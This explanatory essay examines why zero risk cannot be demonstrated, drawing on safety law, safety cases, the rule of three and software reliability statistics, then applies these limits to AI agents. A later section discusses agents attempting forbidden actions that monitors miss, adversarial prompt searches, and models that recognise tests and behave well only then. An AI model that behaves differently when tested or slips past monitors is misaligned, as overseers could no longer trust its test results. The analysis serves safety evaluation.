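# How demands for zero risk distort safety engineering and safety claims

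## What a demand for zero risk asks for

A zero-risk demand requires that the probability of a stated harm be zero, or be shown to be zero, before an activity may go ahead. Legislators have written such demands into law, governments and companies have adopted "zero" as a safety goal, and some campaigners now want comparable assurances from developers of advanced artificial intelligence. Safety engineers can offer evidence that a failure is extremely rare, but not that it will never happen. Anyone who has to answer a zero-risk demand is therefore being asked for more than the evidence can support, and how they respond affects both the safety of the system and the honesty of claims about it.

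### Hazard, risk and what is left over

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. The example comes from *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote mainly for its new staff. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A puddle on the stairs of a locked, empty building is as much a hazard as one in a railway station at rush hour, but it carries almost no risk because nobody is there to slip.

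The two puddles differ in exposure, meaning how many people meet the hazard and how often. *Safety aspects* (2014), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats exposure as one of three things that determine the probability of harm. The other two are whether a hazardous event occurs (someone slips) and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm (by grabbing the rail).

Suppose that 200 people use a staircase each day, that the stairs are wet one day in ten, and that one in 10,000 people who use them when wet will fall. That gives about 0.7 falls a year. If the owner mends the leaking skylight so that the stairs are wet only one day in a hundred, the figure drops to about 0.07, or one fall every 14 years. Rubber treads and a second handrail might halve that, to about one fall every 27 years. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. More work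 would reduce it further, but as HSE tells its staff, nobody can eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping the activity. Closing the staircase would eliminate the risk of falling on it, but people would then take the lift, which has its own risks.

A catastrophic risk is one where the possible harm is enormous or irreversible, however unlikely. A slip on the office stairs does not qualify, but a slip might if it happens at the top of a stairwell during a fire, with several hundred people pressing from behind.

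In ordinary speech, "safe" suggests that no risk remains. ISO/IEC call that a misunderstanding and advise people who draft standards to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as an assurance of freedom from risk. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, similarly defines AI safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk of harm, because people can rarely avoid harm completely.

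Specialists define "tolerable" somewhat differently. ISO/IEC treat it as a synonym for "acceptable". HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes the two. In its usage, society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that someone is controlling it properly, but individuals may still object to having it imposed on them. HSE's usage is more careful, because many people live near hazards they never agreed to.

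### Four things that "zero" can mean

The phrase "zero falls on these stairs" can mean four different things. A council officer might mean it as a condition for opening the building, which the owner fails by not proving that nobody can fall, even if nobody ever does. A manufacturer of stair treads might mean it as a claim about its product, which is false if anyone falls on the treads. An employer might mean it as a numerical target for the year, which is missed if the accident book records a single fall. Or the employer might mean it as an aspiration, a refusal to regard any fall as good enough. The employer can still hold that aspiration after a fall, but not if managers dismiss the fall as unimportant.

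Strictly speaking, only the council officer has demanded zero risk. But people easily shift from one meaning to another, and the best-known zero policy, Sweden's Vision Zero for road traffic, has elements of two of them. Tingvall, who had just become director of traffic safety at the Swedish road administration, recalls a minister asking the agency's managers in the mid-1990s what number of deaths the country should have as its long-term target. He answered "Zero!" and the room went quiet. Parliament adopted the policy in 1997, with the goal that road traffic should kill or seriously injure nobody. But the goal has no deadline, so the country can't miss it in any single year, and it usually works more like an aspiration that gives engineers a direction to work in.

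In factories and on building sites, advocates defend the aspirational reading. Zwetsloot and Kines, in *Vision Zero in Workplaces*, insist that zero is a vision and a long-term ambition and should not serve as a target. They would rather judge a firm by what it does in advance than by its accident counts. Japan's zero-accident campaign, which has run since 1973, is a fair example of this approach. Before a job starts, workers point together at each possible hazard and call out loudly if it is in order. If it isn't, they fix it, but they don't have to prove that an accident is impossible.

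### Absolute duties and qualified duties

Some laws sound like demands for zero risk but work differently. One kind imposes an absolute duty, which someone breaches whenever the harm or hazard is present, whatever it would have cost to prevent. The Court of Appeal applied such a duty in *Stark v Post Office* (2000). In July 1994 a postman in Hull was cycling on his round when part of the front brake snapped and lodged in the wheel, throwing him over the handlebars. The trial judge found that even a rigorous inspection would have missed the defect and that the Post Office had not been negligent. The Post Office still lost on appeal, because regulations required every employer to keep work equipment "in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair", and a bicycle with a broken brake is not in efficient working order.

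The judges relied on a 1949 House of Lords decision about a lift whose brake had failed for no known reason. Lord Morton, one of the Law Lords in that case, explained that such severe wording is meant to spare injured workers from having to prove that their employer could have taken a particular step and did not. An absolute duty of this sort determines who pays after an accident, but nobody had required the Post Office to show, before the postman set off, that his brake could not fail.

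Parliament later decided that the arrangement was too hard on employers. The *Explanatory Notes, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* cite a 2011 review by Professor Löfstedt, who thought it potentially unfair to make employers pay compensation when they had done all that was reasonable. Section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed the general right to sue for breach of such regulations. According to Valentine's *Employers' Liability and the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the change covers accidents on or after 1 October 2013.

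A qualified duty includes a limit in its wording. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer may therefore refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Risk specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

The European Commission thought this too lenient and took Britain to the European Court of Justice. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), it argued that a European directive placed an absolute duty on employers and that the British qualification breached the directive. Even so, the Commission expressly accepted that employers did not have to provide a zero-risk workplace. It also accepted that an employer might assess a risk and find it too small to need any precaution,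 but argued that the employer should still be responsible if that risk led to an accident. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved its case, but it did not endorse the British wording.

### How a safety case works

In high-hazard industries, engineers usually use a safety case to persuade a regulator that a risk is low enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. For the staircase, the top claim might be that the stairs are safe enough for office staff during working hours. Smaller claims would support it, each with its own evidence: the treads grip when wet (test results), cleaners dry spills within ten minutes (their log), and the lights work (inspection records). The owner would also have to state the assumptions, such as that about 200 people a day use the stairs and that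 none of them carries bulky furniture.

A safety case is useful because a sceptic can challenge each part of it. Habli says it exposes reasoning that would otherwise stay implicit, so others can ask whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the assumptions hold, for whom and under what conditions. If the owner turns the office into a nightclub, the old safety argument no longer applies. The conclusion always comes with a degree of confidence, because freedom from unacceptable risk is, in Habli's words, "rarely, if ever, a certainty".

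### What people do when the evidence stops short of zero

The council officer in the earlier example will accept only proof that nobody can fall. The owner has done the work, and the honest conclusion of the safety case is one fall in about 27 years. More testing may support a lower rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The owner now has four options.

One response is to claim zero risk anyway. The stairs are unchanged, but the file now contains a claim that no evidence supports. In the short run this is probably the easiest response, at least where nobody can check.

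Another way to reach zero is to change what counts as a fall. The owner can exclude stumbles caught by the handrail, or falls in high heels on the grounds that the wearer is to blame. Changing what is counted can be legitimate if it is done openly. Sweden's road safety policy openly counts deaths and serious injuries instead of crashes, so its planners favour roundabouts over traffic lights. Drivers collide more often at roundabouts, but at lower speeds, and fewer of them die. It becomes a problem when the owner changes the definition to keep the count at zero and does not tell the officer.

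The owner can also close the stairs or never open the building, and sometimes this is right. HSE holds that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, and it would rule out an activity that carries them. But the operator may proceed after modifying the activity enough to make the risk tolerable. An officer who insists on zero risk accepts no level above it as tolerable, so the stairs stay closed however safe they become.

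Finally, the owner can negotiate a finite standard by asking the officer what rate of falls would be low enough, for which users, and on what evidence. They may argue for months, but they could at least end up both knowing what the owner has to do.

### Strict standards that are not zero

A safety standard can be very strict and still allow some risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, but a fleet that flies 30 million hours a year at exactly that limit would have one such failure about every 33 years on average. The paper also reports that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand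 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Even the design goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life" sounds absolute but does not cover two failures at once.

Some people mistake standards of this kind for zero-risk demands. The fallacies that HSE's guide corrects include the beliefs that "reasonably practicable" entitles inspectors to insist on every possible precaution, and that it means there will be no accidents. The guide is mainly for HSE's own recruits, so hostile critics are evidently not the only people who misread the standard. A critic who makes the same mistake can dismiss a demanding but achievable rule as impossible.

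The distinction matters for AI because current standards are finite and, on some accounts, loose. Developers of the most capable systems mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger set safeguards, and increasingly on marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, and that when baselines shift, total risk can grow even though each increase looks small. Someone who raises these objections is asking for a better finite standard, so a developer who replies that zero risk is impossible has not addressed them.

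It helps to ask whoever sets a standard what evidence would satisfy them. Engineers can describe the evidence needed to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, even if they would struggle to collect it. The dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was partly about what developers would have to show. Calls to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can show it to be safe may or may not set a standard that evidence could meet, depending on what the people making them would accept.

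## Why testing cannot show that a risk is zero

Suppose the council officer relents and accepts a trial instead of a proof, and nobody falls in 300 counted descents of the wet stairs. The trial does not support the "zero" that the owner would like to write in the file. Statisticians interpret such records with a simple formula called the rule of three, which never gives a risk of zero.

### The rule of three

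Let *p* be the probability that a person falls on one descent, and suppose that the descents are independent, so that one person's luck does not affect the next. Each person gets down safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

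(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If people descend a wet staircase 300 times without a fall, the bound is one fall in 100 descents. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were one in 200, about a fifth of 300-descent trials would still have no falls. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the staircase's owner needs 30,000 wet descents without a fall, which takes about four years if 200 people use the stairs each day and the stairs are wet one day in ten. The 99% bound uses 4.6 instead of 3.

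The bound shrinks as *n* grows but never reaches zero, and making it ten times smaller takes ten times as much testing. A clean record is consistent with the stairs being perfect, but also with every rate below the bound.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets the American aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet flying 30 million hours a year would need a century to log that many, and it would be retired before then.

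The figure is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out that a system failing at that rate would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft carries many such systems, so a much looser limit would be hard to defend. But testing cannot show whether a new system meets the figure.

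Engineers can partly get round this for mechanical parts by testing them under far more stress than they will meet in service. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Tests of software give no such assurance, because a program that handles a large number correctly may still fail on a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that particular, non-obvious combinations of events set off software failures, rather than an excess of some measurable stress. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

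Software can have a failure rate even though programs do not wear out. As two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but it receives inputs from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so its errors appear as if at random. They considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission should be one in a billion. A tester running a single copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, about as many as budgets for such expensive systems usually allow, the wait would still be 114,000 years.

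Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

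The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two will err together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, far fewer than any single version would produce. But without independence, the same versions could fail together as often as once in 100 hours, and Butler and Finelli saw no feasible way to establish independence at such low rates. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are hard to handle, so if one team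 gets a case wrong, another is likely to as well.

These limits do not apply equally to every system. Butler and Finelli allow that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could gather the evidence in a little over a year. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save time this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini protest that they never set a fixed numerical limit. "Claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd," they write. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but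 a billion simulated hours provide little evidence if the simulator is unrealistic, or if the software that checks the outputs cannot recognise a wrong one.

### What a long clean record predicts

A manager who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without trouble may care less about an upper bound than about the next 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They first take an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the observer gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), which is the chance of such a clean run at that rate. The chance of surviving another *t* hours, averaged over those weights, is

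*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a one in ten chance of running another 9,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. In general, a clean period has an even chance of being followed by another of the same length, so this observer must see a billion clean hours before expecting a billion more with even odds.

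Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, because an engineer knows who wrote the program and how. So they also asked what an engineer would have to believe before testing in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the engineer has to start with a 46% belief that it would last that long, so the test adds only four percentage points.

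A company's record with similar products supports such a strong belief less than people tend to think. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure next time is still one in twelve, and that assumes somebody could tell that all ten products really were ultra-reliable. Repairs add to the difficulty because a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce a worse one. The engineer therefore needs another long run without failures before trusting the repaired program as much as the old one.

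A clean record is good evidence of modest reliability over a period about as long as the record itself, but weak evidence about a much longer period or a much larger number of users.

### An AI agent with 100,000 clean runs

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. If a developer runs an agent 100,000 times without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per 100,000 runs. If customers then run the agent a billion times a year, the test results are consistent with as many as 30,000 catastrophes a year.

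The figure of 30,000 catastrophes a year is a statistical upper bound. The real number may be zero and is probably far below 30,000, because most runs are dull jobs, such as tidying a spreadsheet, in which a catastrophe is hard to imagine. That reasoning relies on knowledge of the jobs rather than on the test results, so the developer should present it as a separate argument. To lower the statistical bound to one expected catastrophe a year, the developer would need three billion clean runs, which is equivalent to three years of the deployment that the tests are meant to justify.

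Testers keep an agent in a sealed environment where it can do no real damage, so the 100,000 runs would have included no catastrophes however the agent behaved. Testers have to count something else, such as attempts to take a forbidden action, and then estimate how often an attempt would lead to disaster. Suppose the agent makes such an attempt once in 100,000 runs and a monitoring model misses one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected attempt in 100 million runs. This calculation assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the agent's, the same assumption that was made about the voting programs. If developers trained the monitor on much the same data as the agent, the monitor may miss exactly the attempts that this agent makes, and the rate of undetected attempts could be as high as one in 100,000.

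### When the trials are not independent

The calculation so far assumes, in the developer's favor, that each test is an independent draw from the same mix of situations that the agent will meet in use.

Tests that resemble one another violate the first part of that assumption. Suppose the 100,000 runs consist of 100 tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with small changes of wording. If the agent handles every variant of a task the same way, the developer has in effect tested only 100 situations, and the bound is three in 100. After release, a million copies of one model will likewise tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual event, so failures may come in a burst after a long quiet period.

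The way a system is used also changes. Littlewood and Strigini remark that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from test results in another. A record of booking 100,000 restaurant tables is little evidence of how an agent will run a pharmacy. Developers also change the agent itself. Researchers at the University of Sydney have identified a mathematical reason why AI systems can behave differently even after training in almost identical environments, according to the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, in *Виявлено фундаментальне обмеження передбачуваності штучного інтелекту* (November 2026). If so, a clean record for one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next version than the similarity of their training would suggest.

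An adversary chooses situations deliberately rather than drawing them at random. Suppose that one prompt in ten million makes the agent do something disastrous. A random test of 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one. A determined attacker can search for such a prompt, try variations on whatever nearly works, and share the result. From then on the prompt turns up as often as people choose to type it, and the figure of one in ten million no longer predicts how often that will be. Testers can hire attackers of their own, which is well worth doing, but the result depends on how skilled those attackers were and how long they searched, so no formula like 3/*n* converts their failure to find anything into a rate.

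The hardest case is a model that can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results without showing how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI model could behave this way without anyone having planned it. If a model behaves differently in situations it identifies as tests, those runs provide no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose it recognises nine in ten of 100,000 test runs. The remaining 10,000 give an upper bound of three catastrophes in 10,000 runs, or 300,000 in a billion. If the testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, they can't calculate a bound. They have learned that the model can behave well, which is useful, but not how often it fails when it doesn't recognise a test.

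### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some writers go further and argue that safe AI is mathematically impossible. They usually rely on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

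The essay *The hard problem of hard alignment* applies the argument to language models. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given language model would ever advocate violence. For any program and input, someone could build a language model that runs the program on that input and advocates violence if and only if the program stops. The checker's verdict on this model would then reveal whether the program stops. No procedure can determine this for every program and input, so no such checker can exist.

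The proof works, but it does not support the essay's conclusion that preventing language models from advocating violence is impossible. A model that can print only digits will never advocate violence, and anyone can verify this by checking its list of symbols. Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that takes any program as input, always finishes and is always right. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". The essay itself warns against concluding from the theorem that there is no point in trying.

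A model that accepts only inputs up to a fixed length has finitely many possible inputs, so undecidability does not prevent someone from testing them all in principle. The obstacle is their number. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, far too many to test before the universe ends. An agent that can write files and run code is closer to the general programs covered by Rice's theorem, because its memory has no fixed limit.

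*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a more ambitious result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. The result depends entirely on how the paper defines these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem.

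The proof, in its simplest form, uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will always stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, which makes the answer false. If the system gives any other answer, the program stops at once. A safe system therefore cannot answer yes, so the program stops. A human who trusts the system can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but the system can never give the correct answer. Because a human can solve this problem and the system cannot, the system is by definition not an AGI.

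The theorem rules out a system that never errs, that everyone is entitled to assume never errs, and that can solve every problem humans can provably solve. It does not show that an AGI must be dangerous. "Safe" here refers to avoiding false statements, not harm, and declining to answer a trick question about oneself harms nobody. People are open to the same trick, since nobody can correctly answer yes to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan say that real deployments could rely on looser, practical definitions, although they prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers. The result bears on zero-risk demands in one respect. These demands require both safety and grounds to assume it, and the theorem shows that a system meeting both requirements in their strictest form cannot solve certain problems, the simplest of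 which is a contrived puzzle.

Press reports have been less careful. In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* (roughly, "Impossibility of absolutely safe AI proved mathematically"), crediting a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. The story gives no author or title for the study, and the only theorem about programs that it cites is Rice's, which appeared in the same journal in 1953, so it is probably reporting that result as new. The story also presents computing time as a barrier, saying that a computer would need 8.4 quadrillion years to find the shortest route through 30 cities by trying every one. But competent solvers do not try every route, and in 2006 mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Even when checking every case one by one is impractical,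 a shorter proof may exist.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), a genuine paper from the same month, has a title that invites similar headlines. It models an AI that gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can read, and proves that helping the defender involves an unavoidable trade-off while the advice remains public. This result limits how far an AI can be helpful and harmless at the same time, and has no bearing on whether anyone can verify a system.

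### Choosing a system that can be checked

The best reply to the undecidability arguments is that engineers choose which program to build, so they can choose one that is easy to reason about instead of having to verify arbitrary programs. For example, if programmers allow only loops with a fixed limit, every program stops and the halting problem does not arise. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. In 2011 they contrasted nuclear protection software, which can in principle consist of a few lines of code, with the enormous distributed systems of air traffic control.

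Designers can also design systems so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A determined team can test software on 30,000 realistic demands, and by the rule of three, that many without a failure would support the one-in-10,000 figure.

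*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) states that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful safety claim has to be narrow and explicit about what it covers. Such claims are harder to make about today's large AI models, because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. Developers can write and check the software around the model, such as a gate that releases a payment only after a person has signed for it. But an engineer could verify that gate completely and still not know what the model might persuade the person to sign.

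## Why people ask for zero, and the case from irreversible loss

People keep asking for zero risk even though no test can demonstrate it. Psychologists have measured one reason, a preference for eliminating a risk completely, and officials have their own reasons. None of these reasons justifies the demand, but some writers on risk and some AI researchers argue that it is justified, or nearly so, when the loss would be permanent.

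### Paying extra for the last bit of safety

Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk entirely over a larger reduction in total risk. The best-known test comes from Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*. They posted a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and hazardous-waste experts, and 433 people replied. One question described two cities with leaking landfills. The leaks cause eight cancers a year in the larger city, which has two million people, and four in the smaller, which has one million. Half of the respondents had to rank these plans:

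| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cancers prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean both sites partly | 8 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller city's site completely | 8 → 7 | 4 → 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 6 |

Anyone who cares only about the total number of cancers should rank the complete clean-up last. But 42% ranked it above at least one plan that prevented more cancers, and 11% ranked it first. Fairness doesn't explain this, because both cities start with four cancers per million people, and the complete clean-up leaves none in one city and 3.5 per million in the other.

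However, careless answers could account for part of the 42%, because someone who ranked the plans at random would avoid putting the complete clean-up last two times in three. Economists and waste experts showed the preference least. This may be because training reduces a real bias, or because they were more likely to add up the numbers. The sample was also not representative. Only 9% of the legislators replied, compared with 45% of the judges, and Baron and colleagues call conclusions about bias from a mailed questionnaire tentative.

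*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) gives stronger evidence, from a survey of about 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. An interviewer showed each person an invented insecticide at $10 a bottle or toilet cleaner at $2, and explained that it caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers then said how much more they would pay for a version that cut both rates by 5, 10 or the full 15.

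Insecticide users without young children would pay $1.04 for the first cut of 5 in 10,000 in injury risk. They would pay only 34 cents for the next 5, as economists expect, since people usually pay less for each additional unit of the same thing. But they would pay $2.41 for the last 5, which would bring the risk to zero. Parents of young children would pay $1.84, $0.54 and $5.71 for the three cuts. For every combination of product and injuries that the interviewers tried, the last cut was worth at least four times as much as the middle one, and no more than 11% of shoppers valued the middle cut more.

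This extra payment can be rational, because someone who knows a product is harmless can stop worrying about it. But the shoppers offered about as much to remove both injuries together as they offered for removing each one separately. If they had been paying mainly for peace of mind about the bottle, we would expect them to offer a further premium for removing the second injury, since they would have nothing left to worry about only after both were gone.

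Another explanation is that people exaggerate small probabilities. Suppose a shopper treats a risk of 5 in 10,000 as if it were 50 in 10,000, and a risk of 10 as if it were 55. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 then seems to remove 5, but cutting it from 5 to zero seems to remove 50. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people may give small probabilities this extra weight even when they know the true figures.

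Kahneman and Tversky called the extra appeal of a sure thing the certainty effect. In one of their experiments, 78% of people preferred a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% preferred the chance of $45. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone with consistent preferences would choose the same prize both times.

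The people surveyed in Greensboro didn't actually pay, and those who answered the landfill question didn't have to live with the result. Surveys like these can show that people treat the last step to zero differently from earlier steps of the same size, but not how much they would spend on it. Viscusi and colleagues did not design theirs to estimate that. Psychologists have since found that the bias shows up more often in abstract problems than in concrete ones. In a pilot study that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) posted online, many people were satisfied with less than a complete clean-up, especially when digging up the waste would create new risks.

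### How safe people want a self-driving car to be

Self-driving cars are a useful check because people can compare them with something they already accept. Insurance Journal (2018) reported a study in *Risk Analysis* which concluded that the public would want them to be about four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024, in which many would accept a smaller improvement. Only 4% would use an automated car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver, but 37% would use one that was equally safe, 57% one that was slightly safer, and about 75% one that was much safer.

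In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three American studies, with a total of 4,566 participants, to examine why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars. In one study, only 11% said they would ride in a car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. Part of the explanation is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

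People's inflated view of their own driving explains only part of this demand. When the researchers told some participants that most people overrate themselves, those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and also demanded less of human taxi drivers. Their demands of self-driving cars hardly changed. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person.

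In earlier research on betrayal, people reacted worse to harm from a device meant to protect them. Some participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted more total risk to avoid any from the vaccine. Demanding zero risk from a new technology, but not from whatever people would use instead, is a similar choice.

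Wanting an automated car to be safer than the average driver is different from demanding zero risk, and it is often reasonable. The average accident rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver who switched to a car that only matched the average would be less safe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most rejected the average driver as a benchmark, and most accepted the legal standard once they understood that it was higher than average, although they tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any accident they were shown. One participant wanted something near perfection. Another argued that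 machines should get some of the leniency that people get, because nobody bans all drivers after one crash.

These answers are hypothetical too, and passengers may relax after a few uneventful rides. The answers still suggest that most people, when offered a scale, choose a high number short of perfection. Waiting for that level of safety itself leads to deaths, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled.

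### Why officials like a zero

A goal of zero is easy for a government to announce. If Tingvall had given the Swedish minister any other number for road deaths, a politician would have had to tell the public how many deaths were acceptable, and would have been reminded of that number after every death.

A limit of zero also makes breaches easy to spot. A single fall breaks a rule against falls, whereas enforcing a limit of one fall in 27 years takes decades of records. An official who instead demands proof in advance that nobody can fall loses this advantage.

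Distrust is a better reason to ask for zero. Applying a finite limit requires an estimate of the risk, which often comes from the company that wants to sell the product. People in the Department for Transport workshops openly distrusted information from manufacturers and wanted an independent body to check it. Someone who expects the company to understate the risk may sensibly prefer a rule that doesn't depend on its estimates.

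Fear of blame is another reason to ask for zero. A council officer who accepts one fall in 27 years has signed a document that a lawyer can use against the officer after the first fall. If the officer insists on zero, the stairs stay shut and somebody is hurt in the lift instead, few people will trace the injury back to the officer. The incentive is clear, though its effect on decisions is hard to measure. The public may strengthen it by caring who caused a hazard as well as how dangerous it is. In the hazardous-waste survey, 51% preferred making a company clean up its own harmless site to making it spend the same money on a dangerous site that a defunct firm had left behind.

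Even safety cases, which need only argue that a system is safe enough, can contain absolute wording. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite a framework for AI safety cases that includes the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. They object that the framework offers evidence for this claim without an argument connecting the two. The wording is also a problem, because no amount of testing could show that a system poses no risk.

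### Losses that cannot be averaged

The principled case for zero risk, or something close to it, is independent of these reasons and starts from the difference between a loss people can recover from and one they cannot.

Suppose a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 with 90% probability and otherwise takes all of it. Each play turns $1 into $1.35 on average. Someone who stakes everything 20 times in a row has an expected fortune of about 400 times the original stake, but only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having any money left. The average is high because the few winners end up with enormous fortunes. An investor who backs a thousand independent players can collect something close to that average, but humanity can't, because it is in the position of a single player.

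The same thing happens with risks that look small. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ruin within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 1% annual risk of ruin adds up to a 63% chance over a century, and an annual risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 1%. Any fixed annual risk above zero makes ruin practically certain if people keep taking it for long enough, even if it seemed worth taking each year.

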